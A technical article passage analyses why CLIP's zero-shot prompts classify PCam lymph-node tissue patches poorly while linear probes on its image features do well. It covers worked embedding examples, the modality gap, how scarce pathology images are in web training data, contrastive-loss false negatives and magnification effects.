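PCam isn't an outlier among Radford and colleagues' tests either. On most of their 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below the probe, and datasets with high probe scores tended to have high zero-shot scores (a correlation of 0.82). PCam's gap of 22.6 points matters more because it is a two-class test, where guessing already scores 50%. Corrected for guessing, zero-shot CLIP scores 26% and the probe 71%.

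### A worked example

An example using embeddings of three numbers shows how good image features can give useless predictions. Suppose the first number reflects that the picture or sentence is about lymph-node tissue. The presence of cancer in a picture changes the second number, and the mention of a tumour in a sentence changes the third.

| Embedding | Vector |
|---|---|
| Tumour image | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
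| Healthy image | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Tumour prompt | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Healthy prompt | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |

All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their entries. For the tumour image and the tumour prompt this is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

The other three combinations of image and prompt also give 0.48, so the softmax gives each class a probability of 50% at any temperature. But a probe with $w = (0, 1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ classifies every image correctly, because the second number is positive for tumours and negative for healthy tissue. The difference between the prompts, (0, 0, 1.6), is at right angles to the difference between the two kinds of image, (0, 1.2, 0).

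Tilting each prompt by less than 6 degrees, to (0.6, −0.1, 0.794) for tumour and (0.6, 0.1, −0.794) for healthy, makes every answer wrong. The tumour image then has a cosine of 0.42 with the tumour prompt and 0.54 with the healthy one, and these values are reversed for the healthy image. Tilting the prompts by the same amount in the opposite direction would make every answer right.

Accuracy jumps between 0% and 100% here because all the images in a class are identical. Real patches also vary in ways that have nothing to do with cancer. To imitate this, let the third number of each image be a random value $z$, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With the tilted prompts, the score of a tumour image (its cosine with the tumour prompt minus its cosine with the healthy one, up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the sign) is

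$$-0.2 \times 0.6 + 1.587\,z = -0.12 + 1.587\,z$$

This is positive only when $z$ is above 0.076, which happens 40% of the time. Healthy images are also classified correctly 40% of the time, so accuracy is 40%. With the opposite tilt it is 60%, and with no tilt it is 50%. The probe still classifies every image correctly.

CLIP's scores of 48.1% to 65.0% look much like small tilts of this kind. In a space with 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, with either sign equally likely. If the difference between two prompts had nothing to do with how cancer looks, accuracy would probably land slightly above or below 50%, largely by chance.

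The cut-off can also be wrong when the direction is right. Suppose we use the original images, without the random variation, and the prompts are (0.7, 0.1, 0.707) for tumour and (0.6, 0, −0.8) for healthy. The tumour image has a cosine of 0.62 with the tumour prompt and 0.48 with the healthy prompt. For the healthy image, the cosines are 0.50 and 0.48. Both images are classified as tumour, so accuracy is 50%. But the difference between the two cosines is 0.14 for the tumour image and only 0.02 for the healthy one, so the AUC is 1, and moving the cut-off from 0 to 0.08 would classify both correctly.

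The 22.6-point gap between CLIP's zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy on PCam combines the effects of a poor classifier direction from the prompts, a poor cut-off, and information lost in the projection to the shared space. The same labelled patches could easily be used to separate these effects. Refitting only the cut-off on the prompts' scores would show how much accuracy is lost to the cut-off. Fitting a probe in the shared space would then show how much more is lost to the direction, and the rest of the gap would be due to the projection. Radford and colleagues report only the zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a probe on the unprojected features, so their paper doesn't settle how much each effect matters.

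### How many labels a probe needs

A hospital with a new task won't have the 294,912 labelled patches that Radford and colleagues used. Ikezogwo and colleagues fitted probes on 1%, 10% and 100% of PCam's training set, with equal numbers of patches from each class. They describe the training set as 75% of PCam's 327,680 patches, so 1% is about 2,500 patches.

They compared CLIP with three models trained on medical captions: BiomedCLIP; PLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on tissue images from Twitter; and their own QuiltNet, fine-tuned largely on teaching videos. The table compares their probe scores with two sets of zero-shot scores, their own and those that Sun and colleagues got for models of the same names.

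| Model | Zero-shot, Ikezogwo and colleagues (%) | Zero-shot, Sun and colleagues (%) | Probe, 1% of labels (%) | Probe, 10% (%) | Probe, 100% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9 | 53.9 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| PLIP | 58.6 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| QuiltNet | 64.6 | 58.7 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | 53.3 | 84.0 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

Linear probes trained on about 2,500 labels do nearly as well as those trained on a hundred times as many. Using more labels adds 2.4 points for CLIP's probe and nothing for the PLIP and QuiltNet probes. Since the extra labels help so little, the remaining errors come from the limits of what a linear classifier can extract from these features.

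The gap between image features and prompts is clearest in PLIP. A probe on its features reaches 87.3% with 1% of the labels, while Sun and colleagues' prompts get 51.8% from the same model, close to guessing. PLIP's features are also better than CLIP's, by 7 points with 1% of the labels and 4.5 points with 100%, yet its zero-shot score is lower than CLIP's in both teams' tests. Fine-tuning on tissue improved the image features but not the match between those features and the words for the classes.

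BiomedCLIP's results suggest that zero-shot classification can sometimes match a probe. The model scored 84.0% with Sun and colleagues' prompts, practically the same as its probe, but 53.3% with Ikezogwo and colleagues' prompts. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, such as how they resized the patches, but the 31-point difference most likely comes from the phrasing of the prompts.

It would be nice if a handful of labels could stand in for good prompts, but on PCam they can't. The 30 or so labelled patches that a probe needs to match zero-shot CLIP only bring it to 63%. (Radford and colleagues' exact figure is 14.7 per class, which they interpolated from probes fitted on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per class and on the full training set.)

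This is because 30 patches barely constrain a classifier with 1,024 weights. In that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 30 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Many directions fit the 30 labels, and most of them reflect differences in staining or tissue that match the labels by chance. With 2,500 patches, which outnumber the weights, few of these accidental directions still fit. The useful number of labels is therefore probably in the hundreds or low thousands, though these papers don't test the range between 16 per class and 1%.

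Radford and colleagues also tried to combine the two methods by fitting a few-shot probe with a penalty for moving away from the prompts' weights. When they tuned the penalty, the best value was often so large that the result was just the zero-shot classifier. That may be fine for everyday objects, but on PCam it would mean keeping weights that are known to be poor.

### Probes on other kinds of tissue

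On some other tissues, the gap between CLIP's performance with text prompts and with probes fitted to its image features is far wider than on PCam. Ikezogwo and colleagues fitted probes on three more datasets, and the table shows the results for the same small CLIP model (ViT-B/32).

| Test | Classes | Zero-shot (%) | Probe, 1% of labels (%) | Probe, 100% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon and rectum (CRC100K) | 8 | 26.4 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
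| Skin (SkinCancer) | 16 | 5.4 | 84.3 | 89.0 |
| Lymph node (PCam) | 2 | 61.9 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Prostate (SICAPv2) | 4 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 65.8 |

On the skin test, zero-shot CLIP scores below the 6% or so expected from guessing among 16 classes, but a probe on its features reaches 84.3% with 1% of the labels. The contrast is almost as extreme on the colorectal test. CLIP's image encoder can therefore tell the tissues apart on both tests, despite its poor zero-shot scores.

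Prostate grading is the exception. Its classes are cancer grades that differ in how the glands are arranged, and the probe gets only 65.8% even with every label. No prompt can do much better than that with this encoder, so improving the wording alone would be a waste of effort.

These results are another reason not to treat Ikezogwo and colleagues' supervised figures as upper limits. A probe on QuiltNet's features exceeded them on both the prostate test (75.5% against 67.0%) and the colorectal test (95.3% against 94.0%).

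### The modality gap

In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's shared embedding space, the images form one cloud and the texts form another, with empty space in between. People who look for the fault by plotting the embeddings usually find this separation, and it seems to explain the failures. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named it the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. Using 5,000 captioned photographs, they measured a distance of 0.82 between CLIP's average image embedding and its average text embedding, in a space where two embeddings can be at most 2 apart.

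Part of the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that a deep network's outputs lie within a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the outputs of CLIP's two encoders, which are initialised separately, begin far apart.

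The contrastive loss then preserves the gap. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together, the loss rose, and it was lowest at their original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures this effect faded, and closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one model and from almost none (0.04) to 0.75 in the other.

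Other researchers disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap still appeared in an idealised experiment that removed the suspected causes, including differences between the two kinds of input. The paper therefore attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and calls it the "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from the literature, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-type models.

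Whatever causes it, the gap says little about whether a model can classify. The score of an image is $(w_{\text{tumour}} - w_{\text{healthy}}) \cdot x$. Adding the same vector to both prompts leaves their difference unchanged, so the whole text cloud can move anywhere without affecting a single prediction. Adding a vector $v$ to every image changes every score by the same amount, $(w_{\text{tumour}} - w_{\text{healthy}}) \cdot v$. That shifts the cut-off, and so it can make the predictions one-sided, but the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same. (Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after the move complicates this a little.)

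The toy example also shows that the distance between the image and text clouds doesn't determine accuracy. With the prompts (−0.6, 0.8, 0) for tumour and (−0.6, −0.8, 0) for healthy, the centres of the two clouds are 1.4 apart, and every image gets the right label. With (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), the centres coincide, and every image scores the same for both prompts. Accuracy depends on how well tumour and healthy images separate along the direction in which the prompts differ. A two-dimensional plot that mostly shows the distance between images and texts can easily hide that separation.

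Experiments on real tasks support this. CLIP has this gap even on everyday photographs, which it classifies well, so the gap alone can't explain its poor results on PCam. Liang and colleagues tried different gap sizes on five zero-shot tasks and reported the best result for each.

| Task | Accuracy with original gap (%) | Best accuracy after changing the gap (%) | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
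| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 90.1 | 90.8 | larger |
| CIFAR100 (everyday objects) | 66.6 | 67.4 | smaller |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1 | 56.5 | smaller |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9 | 54.0 | larger |
| HatefulMemes | 58.0 | 58.1 | larger |

Liang and colleagues call the effect of the modality gap on zero-shot performance significant, but the largest gain from changing it is 2.4 points, and performance was best with a larger gap on three of the five tasks. None of the tasks involves tissue. Still, closing the gap seems unlikely to recover anything like the 22.6 points that separate CLIP's prompts from its probe on PCam.

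Measuring how well images match their own descriptions can mislead in a similar way. In *PathLang*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested nine pathology and biomedical image-text models on five datasets from four organs, and found that closer alignment between images and text did not necessarily mean better separation between the classes. An image can have equally high cosines with the correct and wrong descriptions. In the toy example, raising all four cosines from 0.48 to 0.9 would still leave a tie.

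Attempts to close the modality gap in already trained models also give little reason to try it on pathology. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two studies, one that shifted the embeddings and one that deleted the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap. Both reported that narrowing the gap can worsen performance on downstream tasks.

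## How little medical imagery the web supplies, and what training does with it

On PCam, CLIP's image features separate cancerous from healthy tissue much better than its prompts do. The simplest explanation is that CLIP saw too few captioned tissue images to learn which words go with which patterns. This fits much of the evidence but doesn't explain all of CLIP's behaviour on PCam. If it is right, the training data is mostly at fault, and a web crawl with more pathology would have produced a better classifier.

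### The hope that the web covers everything

Radford and colleagues gave a version of this explanation in the paper that introduced CLIP. Neural networks tend to do badly on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike anything they trained on. Radford and colleagues say that CLIP does little to solve this problem. They hoped to avoid it by training on so much varied data that any later test would resemble something in the training set, which they call "a naive assumption".

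Radford and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of small scans of handwritten digits that students often train their first classifier on. CLIP gets 88% of the digits right. A linear classifier that uses only the brightness of each pixel does better. When the researchers searched CLIP's training images for near-copies of MNIST digits and for images with similar content, they found almost none. CLIP reads computer-generated text well, and its training set has plenty of it.

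MNIST is a fairly mild case, though. With ten classes, 88% accuracy is what a model would get by knowing the answer for 87% of the images and guessing the rest. The same calculation gives 26% for CLIP on PCam. CLIP had presumably seen many printed digits with captions that mentioned them, so only the style of the MNIST images was new. With lymph nodes, the kind of image may itself have been unfamiliar, and CLIP may rarely have seen the relevant words next to such images. A shortage of similar training images therefore lowers accuracy, but doesn't have to reduce it to near chance.

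### Tissue images in LAION-5B

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can count the tissue images in it. The usual substitute is LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The text in each pair is the image's alt-text, the description a web page supplies for screen readers and search engines. About 2.32 billion of the pairs are in English.

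Two teams have searched LAION-5B for histopathology. Ikezogwo and colleagues found 22,682 pairs for their Quilt-1M dataset, and the PLIP team found 32,041, so LAION-5B has roughly 4 to 5 known histopathology pairs per million. The PLIP figure comes from *STimage-1K4M*, a paper on a dataset of tissue images and gene activity. That paper also lists 116,504 pairs from tweets and 59,869 from replies to tweets, which bring the total to the 208,414 pairs that *Leveraging medical Twitter to build a visual-language foundation model for pathology* gives for OpenPath, PLIP's training set.

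Both numbers are probably too low, because the teams were collecting training data and had no need to find every tissue image. Ikezogwo and colleagues started from 1,000 pathology pairs and retrieved the 3,000 most similar LAION pairs for each, about 3 million results in total. After they removed duplicates and non-English text, 22,682 were left. The searches must have returned many of the same pictures over and over, which suggests that they covered the area around the 1,000 examples well. They would have missed tissue that looks unlike any of the examples. The PLIP team's higher count is another sign that the Quilt-1M search was incomplete. (A few of the retrieved pictures may not be tissue at all, since the steps that Ikezogwo and colleagues list for LAION don't include the tissue classifier they used on their other sources.)

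LAION-5B also probably contains a smaller share of pathology images than the web does. Schuhmann and colleagues started with about 50 billion images and used a small CLIP model to discard English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of the images. A model that matches tissue to text badly will give many correct pathology captions a low score, so the filter probably dropped a larger share of them than of holiday photos. Models trained on LAION would then inherit some of CLIP's weakness in pathology.

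The shortage is specific to general web crawls. *MedPMC* (2026) describes a collection of about 11 million medical image-text pairs from scientific articles, which has grown by more than a million pairs a year since 2020. But images from scientific articles still need careful filtering. In a sample of single-panel images from BIOMEDICA, an earlier and larger collection from the same kind of source, 80.3% were not medical, and statistical figures, graphs and charts made up 42%. In MedPMC, the non-medical share was 4.7%.

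### What the loss does with a rare kind of image

Radford and colleagues point out that each training step works like a small classification test with 32,768 classes and one example of each. What the model learns from a tissue image therefore depends on what else is in the batch. If tissue pairs make up a share $p$ of the data, a batch contains $\lambda = 32{,}768\,p$ of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least two is

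$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

At 4 to 5 tissue pairs per million, the average batch contains about 0.15 of them. Most batches contain none, and about one in a hundred contains two or more.

Applying LAION's rate to CLIP is only an illustration, and CLIP's real rate could be quite different. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's data by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, and they kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. The queries included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024), a theoretical paper on this kind of rebalancing, describes it as making a long-tailed distribution of keywords more uniform, which would raise the share of rare subjects. A single histopathology query that reached the 20,000 limit would have supplied 50 pairs per million.

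| Assumed source of the rate | Tissue pairs per million | Average per batch | Batches with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt-1M count, all of LAION-5B | 3.9 | 0.13 | 0.7% |
| PLIP count, all of LAION-5B | 5.5 | 0.18 | 1.4% |
| Quilt-1M count, English pairs only | 9.8 | 0.32 | 4.2% |
| PLIP count, English pairs only | 13.8 | 0.45 | 7.6% |
| One full CLIP query, 20,000 of 400 million | 50 | 1.6 | 49% |

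Even in the row with the highest share of tissue images, a tissue image typically shares a batch with one or two others and more than 32,000 pictures of other things. Suppose a batch has a single tissue image, with the caption "metastatic carcinoma in a lymph node". The model can match the two without knowing what a metastasis looks like, because it only has to recognise that the picture is a stained slide and that the caption is medical. Once the image's cosine similarity to the right caption is at least 0.2 higher than to any other caption, the loss on that image is below 0.0001, and further training on it changes almost nothing.

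Contrastive training rewards a model for telling tumour from normal tissue only when a batch contains images of both. Suppose a batch has one of each, and the model recognises both as tissue but can't tell which caption goes with which image. It gives each correct caption a probability of 50%, for a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ per image. Averaged over the batch's 32,768 pairs, this adds about 0.00004 to the loss. If this happens in one batch in a hundred, learning the difference lowers the average loss by about 0.0000004, compared with a loss of 10.4 at the start of training.

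That still overstates the incentive, because most pairs of tissue images don't show the same organ. CLIP's training covered 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which is about 390,000 batches. At a rate of one in a hundred, about 3,900 of those batches contained two tissue images. If one tissue image in twenty showed a lymph node (a guess, for illustration), both images would have shown lymph nodes in about ten batches. In some of those, both nodes would have contained tumour or both would have been healthy.

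This would explain why CLIP's features do well in a linear probe while its prompts fail. The image encoder learns texture and colour from many images of fabric, food, animals and landscapes, and some of that carries over to cell nuclei. But the text encoder can learn to link "tumour" and "healthy" to the appearance of tissue only from tissue images with captions.

### Concept frequency

The calculation above predicts that zero-shot accuracy depends on how often a subject appears in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from the class names, captions and prompts of 27 test datasets, and counted how often each appears in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if its caption contained the concept's words and an image-tagging model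 found the concept in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

For the CLIP models, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs that show the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in $f$ adds the same number of points. The relation held across different prompts and model sizes, and for image retrieval as well as classification.

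More common concepts might do better only because the training set is more likely to contain near-copies of their test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and analysed a model trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose in a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency. The same relationship appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts.

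Over two-thirds of the concepts in the study occur at almost negligible rates, and the same concepts tend to be rare in each training set, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. The study's *Let It Wag!* test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

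The 17 classification datasets cover everyday objects, scenes, actions, food, pets, birds, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and countries, and the two retrieval datasets contain ordinary photographs. None of this involved medical images, so applying the result to lymph nodes is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

Because the relation is logarithmic, a given number of new examples helps a rare subject much more than a common one. If $b$ were 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept would add 10 points and require 9,000 new pairs. The same gain for a concept that already has 10 million examples would require 90 million. So if the relation held for tissue, a modest amount of added pathology data should help a lot, and enlarging the web crawl would be an inefficient way to supply it.

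*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) supports this with an experiment that showed the model rare concepts more often than they occur in the data. On ImageNet classes, accuracy again followed the logarithm of a class's frequency in the captions of a 400-million-pair subset of LAION. A model trained with this resampling did better on rare classes than one trained the ordinary way, despite seeing half as many samples, and lost a negligible amount of accuracy on common classes. Changing the frequency gives better evidence that frequency itself matters than a correlation does, though this experiment too concerns everyday classes.

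*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), however, reports only a weak correlation between a class's frequency and its accuracy for two small CLIP models, each trained on a different set of 400 million pairs. Both models did well on some of the rare classes, which were mostly species names such as "barn spider" and "gyromitra" (a mushroom).

The two findings are compatible because both studies averaged accuracy over many classes. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over all the concepts in each frequency band, and the 2026 resampling study averaged over groups of 40 classes. Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual classes, so average accuracy can follow frequency closely even when the accuracy of single classes does not. Frequency is therefore a good predictor of how a model will do on rare subjects in general, but a poor one of how it will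 do on a single test such as PCam.

### Rare words in combination

"Metastatic breast cancer in a lymph node" combines several concepts, and researchers disagree about how well CLIP handles combinations it hasn't seen. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs of objects that never appeared together in a model's training data. The models found the right photograph for a caption about as often with these combinations as with familiar ones, and the average frequency of the individual objects in the training data predicted how well they did.

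Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the number of times a model had seen each object using the geometric mean, which gives rare objects a lot of weight. If a model has seen one object a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary mean is about 500,000. They conclude that the rarest objects limit performance. By this reasoning, many training examples of "photo" or "tissue" wouldn't make up for a lack of examples of "metastatic".

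*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It measures how much more often two concepts appear together in LAION captions than chance would predict, then tests CLIP on generated images that contain both. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, and was 18 points higher for pairs that often occur together than for pairs that seldom do. CLIP was therefore worse at recognising a familiar object when it was shown with something it rarely appears alongside.

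The two studies differ in their images, tasks and measures of co-occurrence, so they don't contradict each other outright. Both deal with visible objects that appear side by side, whereas a metastasis changes the texture of the lymph node itself. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to simple cases of texture and shape, but they haven't tested any.

### What captions leave out

A tissue image helps to teach the word "tumour" only if its caption mentions the tumour. Web captions are unreliable even for everyday subjects. Udandarao and colleagues counted a pair as misaligned when the image and caption shared none of the concepts on their list. The share of misaligned pairs ranged from 5.3% in LAION-400M to 36.5% in YFCC-15M, a set of photographs from Flickr. LAION's figure is probably low partly because its CLIP filter removed pairs that didn't seem to match.

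A caption can pass this test and still be useless for diagnosis. "Lymph node under the microscope" correctly describes every patch in PCam, so it does not help distinguish positive patches from negative ones.

Radford and colleagues found a clear case of this when they checked whether CLIP's training data contained any of their test images. The worst affected test was Country211, in which the model must identify the country where a photograph was taken. CLIP had trained on 21.5% of the test images, but this raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The captions of these duplicates often didn't mention the location, so training on them taught CLIP almost nothing that helped with the task.

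Larger datasets won't necessarily fix this. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes the problem to reporting bias, in which people leave out what seems too obvious or unimportant to mention. For example, people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". Models cope with this gap because colours look similar across objects. "Black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, and black shoes are about the same colour as black horses. Words like "before" are harder to learn, since "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

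The word "tumour" seems closer to "before" than to "black" because it has no single appearance. Cancer looks different in a lymph node, in skin and in bone, so examples from one organ may teach a model little about another. Reporting bias probably affects healthy tissue most, because doctors have little reason to post an image of a normal lymph node and caption it as normal. A two-class test like PCam requires the model to recognise both healthy and cancerous tissue.

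Captions by experts can be uninformative. According to Stanford, whose researchers built PLIP, a typical pathology tweet has an image, a brief description and some hashtags. The hashtags name a subspecialty, such as breast pathology, and are the same for benign and malignant cases. Sun and colleagues note that some users post a slide and comment only on how pretty it is.

Ikezogwo and colleagues took most of their captions from speech in teaching videos, and the speech recogniser made medically important errors. It transcribed "serous carcinoma", a type of cancer, as "serious carcinoma". In one lung case it transcribed "paucity" as "positive", so a remark that there were few inflammatory cells lost its meaning. The team estimates that it got about 0.8% of words wrong, counting only the errors their software caught and replaced. That is a small share, and a caption that never mentions the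 diagnosis probably does more harm than one with a mistranscribed word.

### When two patients deserve the same caption

For each image, the contrastive loss treats every other image's caption in the batch as wrong. This is usually correct for web data, where the other captions describe unrelated things such as shoes or beaches. But if a batch contains images from two patients who both have breast cancer in a lymph node, each caption fits both images, and the loss still treats two of the four image-caption pairs as wrong. Researchers call such pairs false negatives.

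If the two captions have exactly the same words, the damage is limited. The text encoder gives them the same embedding, so each image is equally close to both captions. The correct caption gets a probability of at most 50%, and the loss for those images can't fall below 0.69, however good the model is. When both images are equally close to the shared embedding, the pull from one caption and the push from the other cancel out.

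Training does more harm when two captions mean the same thing in different words, such as "metastatic ductal carcinoma, sentinel node" and "breast cancer that has spread to a lymph node". The model can then lower the loss by matching each image to its own wording. The disease is the same in both pairs, so the model has to tell them apart by something else, such as a darker stain, a different scanner or one hospital's style of writing. Training then moves each image away from an accurate description of it and teaches the model to use details a pathologist would ignore.

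False negatives hardly matter for CLIP's tissue images, because these images rarely appear in the same batch. They matter much more when every pair in the batch is pathology. If 5% of a batch of 256 pathology pairs show lymph-node metastases, that is about 13 pairs, so each of these images has 12 other captions that fit but count as wrong. A model that correctly rates all 13 captions as equally good gives the image's own caption a probability of 7.7%, for a loss of 2.6. Adding pathology data gives the model the comparisons between tissues that it lacked, but it also produces more false negatives.

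Training sets from social media add another source of overlap. Ikezogwo and colleagues collected 133,511 image-text pairs from 55,000 tweets, about 2.4 per tweet, so several images often share one tweet's text. Two pairs from the same tweet would seldom be in the same random batch of 256, so shared diagnoses are probably the larger problem.

Sun and colleagues expected near-identical images to cause trouble in contrastive training, so they removed many of them when they built PathGen-1.6M. They selected 384 patches from each of about 7,300 whole-slide images, which would give 2.8 million patches. They then compared the patches' embeddings and randomly dropped patches with a similarity above 0.88, with more similar patches more likely to be dropped. The final dataset has 1.6 million pairs, so the filter presumably removed about a million patches. However, the filter compares only images, so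 it can keep two metastases that look different but have captions that fit both.

### What coverage alone can't explain

PLIP, which started from CLIP and trained on 208,414 pathology pairs, provides a test of the data-coverage explanation. If tissue images were as common in CLIP's 400 million training pairs as in LAION, CLIP saw about 1,600 to 2,200 of them, roughly a hundredth of PLIP's number. If accuracy on PCam rose with the logarithm of the number of tissue images, PLIP should have gained as much as two tenfold increases in data would give. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it scored 51.8% on PCam, against 53.9% for CLIP, although it beat CLIP by an average of 18 points over their nine tissue tests.

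OpenPath covers 32 subspecialties and may include few lymph nodes with metastases. A count of the relevant captions would help to settle this. If it does include few, the coverage explanation would rest on a shortage of one particular finding rather than of pathology in general, and it still wouldn't explain why the extra data improved PLIP's image features on PCam but not its zero-shot score. A lack of captions that contrast tumour with normal nodes, or false negatives among the captions, would fit that pattern better than a lack of images.

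Coverage also cannot explain why scores differ when the training data is the same. The nine versions of CLIP vary by up to 17 points on PCam, and BiomedCLIP's score differed by 31 points between two teams' tests.

Some kinds of error may also persist with more data. *PathoHR* (2025), a benchmark that alters pathology captions in nine ways to test whether models notice, concludes that training on pathology can improve zero-shot classification but isn't enough for more complex reasoning about tissue. It attributes this partly to the limited size of pathology datasets. But a model can match most captions in a batch to their images by recognising the organ and the stain, so a larger dataset of the same kind might not force it to learn the finer distinctions.

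## Magnification, small patches and whole slides

Web-trained models do badly on pathology partly because captioned tissue images are scarce, and partly because tissue images lack several things that nearly every web photograph has.

A photograph usually has a subject near the middle, which its caption names. A PCam patch shows a hundred or so cells with nothing in particular in the middle, although its label depends only on the central ninth of the patch. Photographs also have a right way up, with the sky above the roofs, whereas a pathologist can turn a slide to any angle without changing its meaning. Web training gives a model no incentive to learn this, so it may score the same patch differently after a quarter turn.

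The third is a meaning that stays the same at different sizes. A dog photographed from twice as far away is still a dog, but tissue shows different things at different magnifications. At 5×, where a pixel covers 2 microns, a pathologist sees how the tissue is laid out. At 40×, where a pixel covers 0.25 microns, individual nuclei fill much of the view and the layout is no longer visible. Size also helps identify cells. Metastatic breast cancer cells stand out in a lymph node partly because they are larger than lymphocytes, and nobody can judge that from a picture without knowing its scale.

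### Enlarging a 96-pixel patch

Most CLIP versions take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first enlarges PCam's 96-pixel patches by a factor of 2.3. Each pixel then covers about 0.42 microns, close to the scale of a 20× image, but the patch still has only the detail of a 10× image.

Enlarging a patch also makes its scale ambiguous. A lymphocyte's nucleus is roughly 7 microns wide, or 14 pixels in a true 20× image, where a tumour nucleus twice as wide takes up 28 pixels. In a PCam patch enlarged to 336 pixels, the lymphocyte's nucleus is about 25 pixels wide, nearly the size of the tumour nucleus at 20×. Captions rarely give the magnification in a form that a model could use to tell the two apart.

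The Vision Transformers then cut the enlarged patch into squares:

| CLIP version | Squares per patch | Tissue width of one square (microns) | PCam zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 6.7 | 48.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 5.8 | 58.8 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 576 | 3.9 | 63.0 |

ViT-B/16 divides images into finer squares than ViT-B/32 but does much worse, so finer squares may not explain why the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 beats the original. Input size probably matters less in itself than whether it matches the images a model trained on.

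*Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Enlarging PCam patches to 512 pixels instead of 224 lowered the accuracy of linear probes on UNI, an image encoder trained on tissue images without text, from 93.7% to about 89%. After extra training on enlarged tiles, the researchers' own encoder reached 95.1% at 392 pixels, compared with 94.8% at 224 pixels before that training.

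### Blur, colour and pen marks

Real slides also vary in focus, staining and scanner. In *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2024) imitated this variation by altering test images in seven ways, at four strengths each. They tested PathCLIP, a model trained on over 200,000 pathology image-text pairs from research papers, books and an online atlas. The test images were 1,144 bone images in three classes (no tumour, living tumour and dead tumour) and 8,406 lung patches (6,574 tumour and 1,832 normal).

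The table gives the lowest zero-shot accuracy across the four strengths of each change.

| Change to the image | Bone (%) | Lung (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.1 |
| Brightness | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| Blur | 59.5 | 21.8 |
| Lower resolution | 60.0 | 22.4 |
| Saturation | 59.3 | 71.0 |
| Hue | 56.4 | 38.5 |
| Pen marks | 56.3 | 43.5 |

Blur and low resolution did by far the most harm on the lung test, but on the bone test hue changes and pen marks did slightly more.

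PathCLIP's 21.8% accuracy under the strongest blur exactly equals the share of normal patches in the lung test. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.078, the same as a model would get by answering "normal" every time. So rather than guessing at random, PathCLIP labelled practically all 6,574 tumour patches as healthy.

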